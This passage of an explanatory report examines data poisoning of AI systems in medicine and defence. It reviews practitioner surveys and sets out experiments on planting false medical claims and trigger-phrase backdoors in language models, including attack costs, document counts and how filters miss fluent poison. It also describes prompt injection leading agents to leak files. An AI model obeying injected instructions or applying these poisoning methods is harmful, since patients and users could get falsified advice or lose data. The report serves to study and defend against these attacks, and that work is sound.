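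Restricting access to a dataset, however, doesn't stop an attacker from altering a web page before a company copies it into the dataset. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1 per cent used no public data, but at least 42 per cent took 1 per cent or more of their data from public sources, and about 17 per cent took more than half.

Grosse and colleagues compared these shares with the amounts of data that attackers alter in academic experiments, using counts from an earlier review by Cinà and others.

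| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers in which the attacker alters this much | Backdoor papers in which the attacker alters this much | Respondents who take this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

About a fifth of respondents didn't answer this question, and the last two percentages are estimates. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many poisoning papers study a situation that is rare in practice. Respondents tended to use either very little public data or a lot, while most experiments fall in between.

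Part of that gap may come from the questionnaire, which as printed has no option between "10%–15%" and "25%–50%". A respondent whose data was 20 per cent public had no correct answer, which would make the middle range look emptier than it was.

A better argument for their conclusion is that the share of data from public sources is only the most an outsider could alter through those sources. A company might take 60 per cent of its data from thousands of websites, and an attacker who controls one of those sites might control 0.01 per cent. The researchers estimate that an attack requiring 5 per cent of the data could affect 40.6 per cent of the models in their sample, but the attacker would have to alter enough of the public data, and the researchers don't know what checks companies run on it.

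To produce the largest dose changes in the warfarin experiments, an attacker had to alter more of the training data than an outsider could in most of these organisations, but the cruder attack by Müller and colleagues needed only 2 per cent. Grosse and colleagues cite several attacks on image systems that work with less than 3 per cent and call for more research on attacks of this kind. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt attacks that need a large share of the data, but much weaker reason to doubt these smaller ones.

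Attackers can also reach a company through a third-party model. Of the respondents, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned such models, meaning they continued training them on their own data. Only 24.3 per cent said they used no third-party models. If the supplier's training data was poisoned, the company's model could be affected even though nobody had tampered with the company's own data.

The survey doesn't cover companies that only use a commercial chatbot, because the researchers excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Such companies usually can't inspect the training data. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 meeting on software supply chains raised this problem, and it suggests that a list of what went into a model would be valuable. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that developers closely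 supervise the data used in the later stages of training a language model, such as example instructions and people's ratings of answers, and that many poisoning studies assume access an ordinary user wouldn't have. Keeping the data private makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with, but customers then have to take the developer's word for its quality.

### Why so few had defences

Few practitioners defended against poisoning, although they ranked it first. To find out why, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*. They recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half of the participants didn't know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place.

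Most practitioners had never had a reason to learn about data poisoning. Their employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing, and their clients didn't ask for protection against attacks on models. Three had come across the subject at university, but none of them could describe a concrete defence. Many participants said they would look for ready-made software, but none knew of the several tools that existed.

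It was also often unclear whose job this was. One participant said it belonged to the security programmer, another thought web developers would handle it, and a third said that nobody at the companies where they had worked cared. Data scientists and security staff rarely worked together. A bank employee said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds".

Even people who liked the idea of a defence expected other priorities to come first. Projects were short, and specialists were expensive. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one participant thought a bank would refuse to accept that because it would lose money.

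These interviews cast some doubt on the most common reason respondents to the 2022 survey gave for dismissing poisoning, which was that outsiders couldn't reach their data. Several interview participants considered their data internal and therefore safe without knowing what anyone had done to protect it. Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had gathered the data, and one said that the team simply got it from the client and trained on it. Some of the 14 survey respondents who gave this reason may also have assumed their data was safe without checking.

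None of the 21 participants monitored their models for attacks, which is a reason to be cautious about the low number of reported attacks. One team did compare its current data with the previous month's to check for changes, which might catch crude poisoning by accident but would probably miss a targeted attack.

No participant listed healthcare as their field, but three worked with military or government data, and their experiences differed sharply. A data scientist at a defence intelligence agency was the only participant who had been assigned work that explicitly considered attacks on models. "We see it all the time," this person said, adding that the agency's data suppliers often had to be told that the threat was real. The remark was about attacks on machine learning in general, so we can't tell from it how many involved poisoning.

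Another participant had worked on radar for a defence contractor and considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". The third, an intern who classified aerial images using government data, said colleagues hadn't come across this area of research either.

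## What security leaders reported in 2025 and 2026

IO, formerly ISMS.online, sells software that helps organisations comply with security standards. Its September 2025 press release, IO (2025), said that 26 per cent of surveyed organisations in the UK and US had fallen victim to data poisoning in the past year. Only two of the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey had described a case. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) said that people had previously considered such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

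### What IO asked

*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) presents the results of a survey that the polling firm Censuswide ran for IO in July and August 2025. Censuswide asked 3,001 security managers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, what types of security incident "has your business experienced in the last 12 months, if any". The managers reported "AI data poisoning" slightly less often than malware infections (29 per cent) and cloud breaches (27 per cent), but much more often than ransomware (19 per cent).

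The report includes no definition of poisoning for respondents. The press release describes it as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, which is the usual meaning, but we don't know whether the managers had this in mind. Some may have been thinking of training data damaged by accident, or of a false document that a chatbot had looked up. An organisation that only rents a chatbot has no training data of its own to poison, but its security manager could still have chosen the answer.

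### Why 26 per cent is hard to believe

Chance can't explain the result, because the margin of error on 26 per cent in a random sample of 3,001 people would be about 1.6 percentage points. Other results from the same poll are very strange, so the problem is more likely to be the answers themselves.

Seventy-one per cent of respondents said their organisation had been fined for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules in the past year. In the 2024 edition, the share reporting no fine was zero, which would mean that regulators had fined every organisation in the sample. Muncaster calls the rise in the share reporting no fine, from 0 to 29 per cent, "heartening". Over the same period, the share reporting authentication breaches rose from 2 to 20 per cent, and the share who considered having too many separate IT tools a problem rose from 1 to 35 per cent. Changes this large probably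 come from the questionnaire or the sample.

The poll would produce its figure of 26 per cent if 1 per cent of the organisations had suffered poisoning and all reported it, and a quarter of the others chose the answer by mistake. That error rate is high, but not absurd for a poll in whose previous edition every respondent reported having been fined.

The 2022 survey asked people to describe what had happened, which made it possible to tell sabotage from a badly configured filter. IO's published results include no descriptions of individual poisoning cases and no information about which models the attackers poisoned or how anyone found out.

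The two surveys also had different respondents. A security manager hears about more kinds of incident than a data scientist does, which could explain some of the gap. But whoever builds the model would probably be the first to notice poisoned training data, and according to the 2023 interviews, data scientists and security staff rarely worked together.

Many organisations don't know whether they have had an AI-related security incident. In a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells protection for AI systems, 31 per cent didn't know whether they had experienced an AI security breach in the past year. *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* (Alsop, 2026) reports a poll by the professional body ISACA in which 35 per cent couldn't say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them. A targeted poisoning attack is harder to notice than either,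 so it would be surprising if a quarter of organisations had detected one.

IO also has a commercial interest in the result. In the press release, its chief executive recommends adopting frameworks such as ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI that IO's platform supports. A sponsor can get an alarming headline without falsifying data if it offers respondents a vague answer and publicises how many choose it.

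Some of the increase since 2022 could still be real. More organisations use AI now, and victims may keep quiet. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53 per cent of respondents admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash. But 26 per cent of IO's sample is about 780 organisations, while NIST's catalogue, published earlier in 2025, lists three documented cases from all previous years. If hundreds of companies in two countries had noticed poisoning within a year, far more cases would probably have become public.

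The poll is therefore poor evidence of how often poisoning happens. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI security, argues that organisations should start collecting data on AI incidents before attacks become a bigger problem. A register of confirmed cases would miss undetected attacks, but it would at least show what victims mean by poisoning.

### Other incident figures have similar problems

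Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) is even harder to interpret. The IT services company surveyed 201 senior security leaders in the US and reports that 93 per cent had experienced prompt injection and 92 per cent had experienced "context poisoning", which presumably means corrupting the material a model reads while it works. Yet only 83 per cent had experienced any AI-related security incident in the past two years.

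Some leaders may have counted failed attempts as experience of prompt injection but not as incidents. Alternatively, the 93 per cent might be the share with any AI incident among people who named prompt injection as a concern, in which case we could infer almost nothing from it about how common prompt injection is. Cognizant does calculate incident rates for subgroups elsewhere in the report, such as organisations with a chief information security officer in charge. The same doubt applies to Cognizant's claim that data poisoning is among the threats with the highest incident rates.

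A clear survey question about "AI incidents" may still have little to do with attacks on models. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'* (2026) describes a survey of 1,042 professionals by the security company Check Point. The survey's three categories of incident were unauthorised use of AI tools, attacks using AI-generated content such as phishing messages, and leaks of sensitive data through AI services. None of these requires tampering with a model or its training data.

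### How the list of options changes the ranking

Surveys of concern are more useful here, since people can say what worries them without having detected an attack. Darktrace, another security company, surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Thirty-four per cent of respondents named "model integrity risks" as a top concern about AI. That option covered both poisoning and adversarial attacks, so at most 34 per cent chose it because of poisoning. Some people who worried about downloading a poisoned model may instead have chosen supply-chain risks, which 23 per cent named.

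The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports a survey of 300 IT and security professionals that listed data poisoning as a separate concern. Only 10 per cent named it as their top concern, compared with 52 per cent for data exposure. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance interprets the result as a sign that organisations are neglecting threats specific to AI, but the respondents may have judged, perhaps correctly, that a leak was more likely.

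Poisoning ranked much higher in the consulting firm PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), which surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders between May and July 2026. Among security and risk leaders, 52 per cent ranked it as one of the AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) explains that these leaders placed it in their top five. If the list had ten entries, random choices would put each one in the top five half the time, so 52 per cent may not be much above average.

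| Survey | What respondents chose | Result for poisoning | What scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 interviews | The attack on machine learning that would affect them most | 10 of 28 organisations | Nothing |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Their top concern about AI security | 10% | Data exposure (52%), compliance (16%), model integrity (12%) |
| Darktrace | Their top concerns about using AI | 34%, combined with adversarial attacks | Data exposure (61%), privacy violations (56%), misuse (51%), software flaws (49%), unauthorised access (39%) |
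| PwC | The AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for | 52% | Autonomous botnets (53%) |

Poisoning ranks near the top when the other options are mostly unusual attacks involving AI, and lower when respondents can choose a data leak instead. This fits the 2020 interviews, in which organisations still emphasised traditional security. The low scores in the newer surveys therefore don't show that fear of poisoning has declined.

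Channel Dive reports that the integrity of training data was among the top AI concerns of 2,800 executives and security practitioners in a recent survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Integrity is close to poisoning as a concern, but it also covers accidental errors, which are a good reason to worry about training data even without an attacker.

It is also hard to tell how prepared organisations are. In IO's poll, 86 per cent said they felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, whereas PwC's respondents ranked it among their weakest points. Both results could be true, because a company can feel prepared for everything and still have to name five weak points. But the previous section's accounts by practitioners of their own work give little reason to think that so many organisations are prepared.

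### How language models and agents moved prompt injection to the top

Prompt injection was not on the 2020 list, but it now comes first in the best-known ranking of risks for language-model applications, published by the software-security non-profit OWASP. The 2025 edition puts data and model poisoning fourth, behind prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and supply-chain risks. In the first edition, from 2023, prompt injection was also first and training-data poisoning was third.

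These positions come from expert judgement. For the first edition, volunteers proposed 43 possible risks and reduced them to ten through several rounds of voting. The list helps developers decide what to check, but a higher position doesn't mean that anyone has counted more attacks. The 2025 edition also has a separate entry, in eighth place, for weaknesses in the stores of documents that models search, so someone who counts retrieval poisoning as data poisoning would find poisoning under two entries.

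Security staff may not agree with OWASP's ranking. Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an online poll with 169 participants, asked which of the risks most concerned them for the immediate future. Its options match the 2023 edition. Training-data poisoning came third with 21 per cent, and prompt injection came seventh with 13 per cent. Insecure output handling, meaning that other software trusts a model's output without checking it, came first with 40 per cent. The poll is small and its participants chose to take part, but it suggests that some people responsible for security worried more about poisoning than about prompt injection.

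It makes practical sense for OWASP to rank prompt injection above data poisoning, because an outsider can often attempt prompt injection just by sending an email, whereas few organisations give outsiders access to their training data.

Agents, AI systems that use tools such as web browsers and email to carry out tasks, also increase the damage from prompt injection. A chatbot that can only write text will give a bad answer if it follows a hidden instruction, but an agent might send a confidential file to the attacker or change a record. Marta Janus, a researcher at HiddenLayer, says prompt injection is "no longer just a model flaw" once agents can browse the web and run code. In HiddenLayer's survey, agents were involved in one in eight reported AI breaches.

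In a 2026 survey of more than 300 security professionals, the most common concerns were the data an agent handles as it works and the credentials it uses to reach other systems, Zeltser writes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. That data includes prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's memory. The AI Defense Matrix, the framework behind the survey, lists this "runtime" data, the target of prompt injection and retrieval poisoning, separately from training data. So the respondents' biggest data worry was about what the model reads after training.

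This doesn't make poisoning obsolete. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the company's report, lists "data poisoning and backdoors" first among five threat areas to watch, although it doesn't claim that the order is a ranking. It warns that very small amounts of poisoned data can affect a model, including in healthcare. The survey results in the press release include no figure for poisoning. (The web page also refers to more than 500 security professionals, twice as many as the press release.)

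The most common source of AI breaches in that survey was malware hidden in public collections of models and code, at 35 per cent. Opening an infected model file may run a malicious program, even if the model gives good answers. This is an ordinary software attack, and checking the training data wouldn't prevent it. The same download could also contain a backdoored model, which a malware scanner would probably miss because the harmful behaviour is in the model's parameters.

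### What hospitals and armed forces have said

No public survey seems to ask hospital staff or military personnel to rank poisoning against other attacks. General surveys include some of these people but provide little information about them. In PwC's survey, 10 per cent of respondents came from healthcare and 3 per cent from government, but the published summary doesn't break down the poisoning result by sector.

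Darktrace reports healthcare separately only for concern about broad kinds of AI. Of its healthcare respondents, 78 per cent were concerned about the security of outside chatbots and similar tools, 77 per cent about agents and 74 per cent about models built in-house. Darktrace labels these people "extremely or very concerned", but that can't be right, because only 44 per cent of the whole sample were that concerned about outside tools, while every sector shown is above 70 per cent. The sector figures must also include people who were moderately concerned. Counted the same way, the figures for the whole sample are 76, 77 and 71 per cent.

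Healthcare was therefore close to average. Its 74 per cent for in-house models was the highest of the five sectors shown, three points above the average. A hospital that trains its own model has training data that someone could poison, so the higher figure may partly reflect fear of poisoning. It is weak evidence of that, because the difference is small and people could worry about an in-house model for many other reasons.

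For defence, the nearest equivalent is a survey of 111 US national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked them to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security. Seventy-two per cent put adversaries misusing AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. Thirty-nine per cent included "Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems", the option that would cover poisoning, and the same share included people gradually handing over decisions to AI.

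These respondents knew the field well. Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, and nearly half of those had served in the Department of Defense. But the survey used a convenience sample recruited through professional networks, and the researchers didn't randomise the order of the options. The survey also grouped poisoning with every other weakness in AI systems under one option, so we can't tell how many of the 39 per cent who chose it had poisoning in mind.

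The 42 people who answered the survey's section on nuclear weapons worried mostly about mistakes. When asked about using AI in nuclear command and control, 62 per cent put erroneous or ambiguous warnings among the biggest risks, and the same share chose people trusting the machine too much under time pressure. In their written answers, most regarded accidental escalation, rather than a deliberate attack, as the main danger. A poisoned warning system could also cause accidental escalation, and the officers reading the warning would have little time to find out whether the error was deliberate.

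When respondents did consider attackers manipulating AI systems, they expected basic security failures to be the biggest cause, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They expected the same of stolen model weights.

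## False medical text in the training of language models

Experiments, unlike surveys, can show whether an attacker could poison a medical AI system. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on language models. In it, a tiny share of false medical text in the training data made models produce more harmful statements, while their exam scores stayed the same.

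In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from the open web, so an attacker may be able to add to it just by publishing something online.

### How the experiment worked

Alber and colleagues used The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have trained models on. They chose 20 topics from each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and searched The Pile for them. The search found more than 14 million mentions, in about 4.5 per cent of all documents, according to TechSpot. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest.

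Most of the mentions came from PubMed, a collection of medical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. The paper's supplement classifies PubMed as "stable" because an outsider can't simply upload text to it. A significant number of mentions also came from Common Crawl, a huge copy of the open web, which the supplement classifies as "vulnerable". The supplement also classifies Wikipedia as stable, but notes that someone could edit an article just before a developer copies it.

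The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to generate 50,000 false articles for each field, written like research papers but contradicting accepted medical practice. With 5,000 articles per topic, they attacked ten topics in each field and could use the other ten for comparison.

The researchers used small models that they trained themselves, according to the supplement, and no commercial ones, although a statement from their hospital, NYU Langone, describes them as injecting misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the poisoned models' training text. Later experiments used lower poison rates and included models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 105 billion tokens.

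The researchers tested the models by giving them the beginning of a sentence, such as the name of a topic followed by "treatment" or "risks", and letting them continue. They read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, about other medical subjects too.

The two higher poison rates are less modest than they sound. All 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5 per cent of documents, so if they were equally common, ten of them would appear in about 0.75 per cent. A model with 1 per cent of its training text devoted to lies about those ten topics may have seen more false text about them than genuine text. This compares documents with tokens, so it is only a rough guide. (TechSpot describes the rates as shares of the relevant information, but in the supplement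 they are shares of all training tokens.)

The lowest poisoning rate was 0.001 per cent of the tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as saying that replacing this share with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This presumably means percentage points, because a relative increase of 4.8 per cent would turn 7 harmful passages in 100 into about 7.3, a difference too small to detect by reading a few hundred passages.

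Carew, who summarised the paper for physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038 for this result. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about one in 26 experiments. That is fairly weak evidence for the paper's most quoted number. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one training dataset.

### Turning 0.001 per cent into articles

A share of 0.001 per cent is one token in every 100,000, or a million tokens in a training set of 100 billion. The researchers estimated this as 2,000 articles, which works out at about 500 tokens each, and said generating them cost $5. They made the same calculation for Llama 2, a model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. The last row of the table extends their figures to a larger training set.

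| Size of training set | 0.001 per cent of it | False articles needed | Cost of generating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 1 million tokens | 2,000 | $5 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 20 million tokens | 40,000 | under $100 |
| 20 trillion tokens | 200 million tokens | 400,000 | about $1,000 |

The cost covers only writing the articles. The attacker also has to publish them where a developer will collect them and get them past the developer's filters, which is much harder with 400,000 articles than with 2,000. If an attack does need a fixed share of the data, training on more text gives developers of large models some protection.

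### Why medical exams missed the damage

Alber and colleagues gave the models five standard medical tests, with about 6,500 questions in total. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones.

This is typical of targeted poisoning. If 65 of the 6,500 questions concerned the attacked topics, and poisoning caused wrong answers to an extra 5 per cent of those, about three answers would change and the overall score would fall by 0.05 percentage points. Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on medical licensing questions, so their scores can't fall much further.

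A larger model gave a similar result. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a finished model with 9 billion parameters, on text containing a false claim about the spleen. They trained another copy on the same text with the claim corrected. On a general exam of 14,042 questions, the copy trained on the false claim scored 8.0 points lower than the original model, but only 0.2 points lower than the copy trained on the true one. Almost all of the drop came from the extra training itself, so one couldn't tell from the exam score which copy had learned the falsehood.

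Even a direct question about the poisoned fact can miss part of the effect. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then had them play a game in which a fixed rule chose a city from their yes-or-no answers. Some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led to the false one more often than before. By analogy, a medical model might name the right drug in an exam and still give worse advice about a patient who needs it.

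### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also designed a way to check what a model writes against a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact has three parts, such as "drug A, may treat, disease B". Their graph contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 facts, which software had extracted from medical papers.

The check uses GPT-4 to break an answer into three-part statements. A smaller model then matches the terms in each statement to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the resulting statement isn't in the graph, the check treats it as false.

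Denials need special handling because the graph mostly lists things that are true. Given the statement "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the check looks for "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke", doesn't find it, and accepts the denial. But if a real treatment is missing from the graph, the check will also accept a false claim that the treatment doesn't work. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to write this kind of falsehood, among others.

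The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, but about one in five of the passages it flagged were harmless (a precision of 80.3 per cent). The F1 score in the abstract, which combines these two percentages, is 85.7 per cent.

These numbers make the check look better than it is, because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1 per cent. Together, the figures imply that about 71 per cent of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56 per cent of the harmless ones.

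In real use, harmful answers would be much rarer. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 70 are harmful, roughly the rate that TechSpot reports for wrong answers at the lowest poison rate. With the same error rates, the check would catch 64 of the 70 but also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless answers. A doctor would get about eight false alarms for every real one and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

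The check had an F1 score of 99.3 per cent on statements taken from the graph itself, so the matching works well and most of the errors must come from gaps in the graph or from mistakes in breaking down the text. A more complete graph could reduce the errors. In the NYU Langone statement, Eric Oermann, who led the team, says that the method "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs". Given the published error rates, it is closer to a first filter that needs a second check after it.

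### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the idea that a larger training set dilutes poisoned data. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

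The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and ran every combination three times.

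The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The second figure is about a sixth of the lowest rate in the medical experiment. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was no weaker against it.

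The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that a model just reproduces the proportions in its training data. If m false examples and c genuine examples show what should follow a given phrase, the model will continue falsely with probability

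> m / (m + c)

A nonsense trigger never appears in clean text, so c is zero and the probability is 1, however much clean text the model trains on. For a common drug with 250 false statements about it and 100,000 genuine ones, the probability is about 0.25 per cent. If the developer doubles the training set, and the number of genuine statements doubles while the number of false ones stays the same, the probability falls to about 0.12 per cent.

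Real models don't just count examples, and Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But the calculation shows that clean data dilutes poison only if some of it contradicts the poison.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does face dilution. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training text and measured the damage to a model's predictions on clean text. The damage approximately followed

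> Δ = C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants that varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. A lower poison rate therefore does less damage. This attack conflicts with all the clean text at once, whereas a backdoor conflicts with almost none of it.

### Does the result apply to false medical claims?

If the simple calculation is right, teaching a model a falsehood about a common drug should require a certain share of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents. The evidence on this is mixed.

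Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted one-sided comparisons without any trigger, such as claims that Pfizer's vaccine was better than Moderna's, Boeing better than Airbus, and Citroën better than Renault. They then measured how often each model rated a statement favouring the promoted company as more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent.

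Graf and colleagues report their poison rates as shares, but they trained larger models on proportionally more text, about 40 tokens per parameter. Readers can therefore estimate how much false text each model was trained on, and compare models trained on similar amounts of it.

| Parameters | False text, approximately | Share of training text | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 tokens | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
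| 709 million | 280,000 tokens | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 million tokens | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 2.8 million tokens | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In both pairs, the larger model was trained on about as much false text as the smaller one but about 11 times as much clean text, and the effect was about as strong. The amount of false text seems to have mattered more than its share of the training data, even without a trigger. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which could have offset some of the dilution, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

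There was also little other text to contradict these comparisons, since few web pages directly compare Pfizer's vaccine with Moderna's on, say, global distribution, and many of the questions have no clear answer. A claim that a standard blood pressure drug doesn't work would contradict a vast medical literature, so this result doesn't show that a few thousand documents could make a model repeat it.

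The number of documents needed varies a lot between experiments. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model accepted 8 per cent of the facts with one document per fact and 28 per cent with 100. With 500, twice the number that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, it accepted only 32 per cent.

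Yet Tian and Rizoiu overwrote some of the best-known facts. They trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements for each false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. In the game, though, the share of choices for the false capital rose by only 2 to 14 percentage points.

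These models were trained on the false statements in concentrated form, after their original training had finished. An attacker who plants web pages can't do this, because the pages get mixed in with the rest of the training data, but someone with access to a hospital's fine-tuning data might be able to.

The figure of 250 documents therefore shouldn't be applied to medical falsehoods in general. It could apply to a medical backdoor, in which a rare phrase makes a model recommend the wrong treatment, although Souly and colleagues warn that more complicated behaviour might need more data. Rare drugs should be easier targets than common ones, because less genuine text contradicts the false claims. For widely discussed treatments, the best evidence is the experiment by Alber and colleagues, in which about 2,000 articles had a small effect on a small model.

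### Later training and filtering

Between pretraining a chatbot and releasing it, developers usually put it through instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. These stages can undo some of the effects of poisoned data.

Graf and colleagues instruction-tuned their poisoned models on clean examples. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the tuning reduced the increase in that preference from 19.0 points to 2.6. The trend is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger, and it may not hold for them.

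Souly and colleagues tested whether later training would remove their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This was an easy test for the defender, since the examples targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know. The researchers also cite conflicting earlier work, including a study in which backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

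Alber and colleagues had less success. Fine-tuning a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not significantly reduce its harmful output. Neither did telling a model to follow the best medical evidence or giving it relevant abstracts from PubMed. But their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the last two methods had little chance of working. They acknowledge in the supplement that results might differ for models with that training.

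Some effects of a falsehood may also remain after it is corrected. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the true capitals, the direct answers recovered but the decisions in the game did not. A developer who fixes a wrong answer about a drug would therefore also need to test the model's advice about patients.

Developers can also remove poisoned text before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a false comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplied together, these figures imply that a false comment would end up in the training set about 0.13 per cent of the time.

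At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. The researchers consider this possible with automated posting, though they simulated the attack without posting on real sites. Their comments averaged under 40 words, whereas the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Matching the million tokens in the vaccine experiment would take many more comments.

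Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. A filter can recognise random tokens fairly easily, but a fluent paragraph with a wrong medical claim looks like any other. The gibberish backdoor is easier to plant than false medical text and easier to filter out, which is another reason not to use it as a measure of the risk from such text.

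### Poisoning what a medical model looks up

Retrieval poisoning is a risk for medical systems that look up similar cases, such as old X-rays with their reports. These systems retrieve only a few documents for each question, so a false one has few others to compete with.

In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on models that answer questions about chest X-rays. The most damaging attack paired images with reports that subtly contradicted them. At its heaviest setting, labelled 35 per cent, it lowered one model's F1 score from 58.0 to 47.1. False reports alone lowered the score to 53.7. False images alone seem to have done no harm, since the score rose slightly to 59.1, although the paper describes this as a decline.

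If 35 per cent was the share of the collection that was false, the test was not very realistic. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a more realistic attacker, who adds 40 false entries, less than 1 per cent of the collection, without knowing what users will ask. The attacker slightly alters medical images so that the system retrieves them for many different questions, and attaches a misleading report to each image. They tested the attack on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

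Yang and colleagues note that attacks that use obvious medical errors often fail, because the model rejects or corrects the errors using what it learned in training. They therefore changed judgements on which doctors might reasonably differ, such as how serious a finding is, which of two similar-looking diseases it suggests, or how soon the patient needs another scan. A doctor reading the answer would also be less likely to notice these errors.

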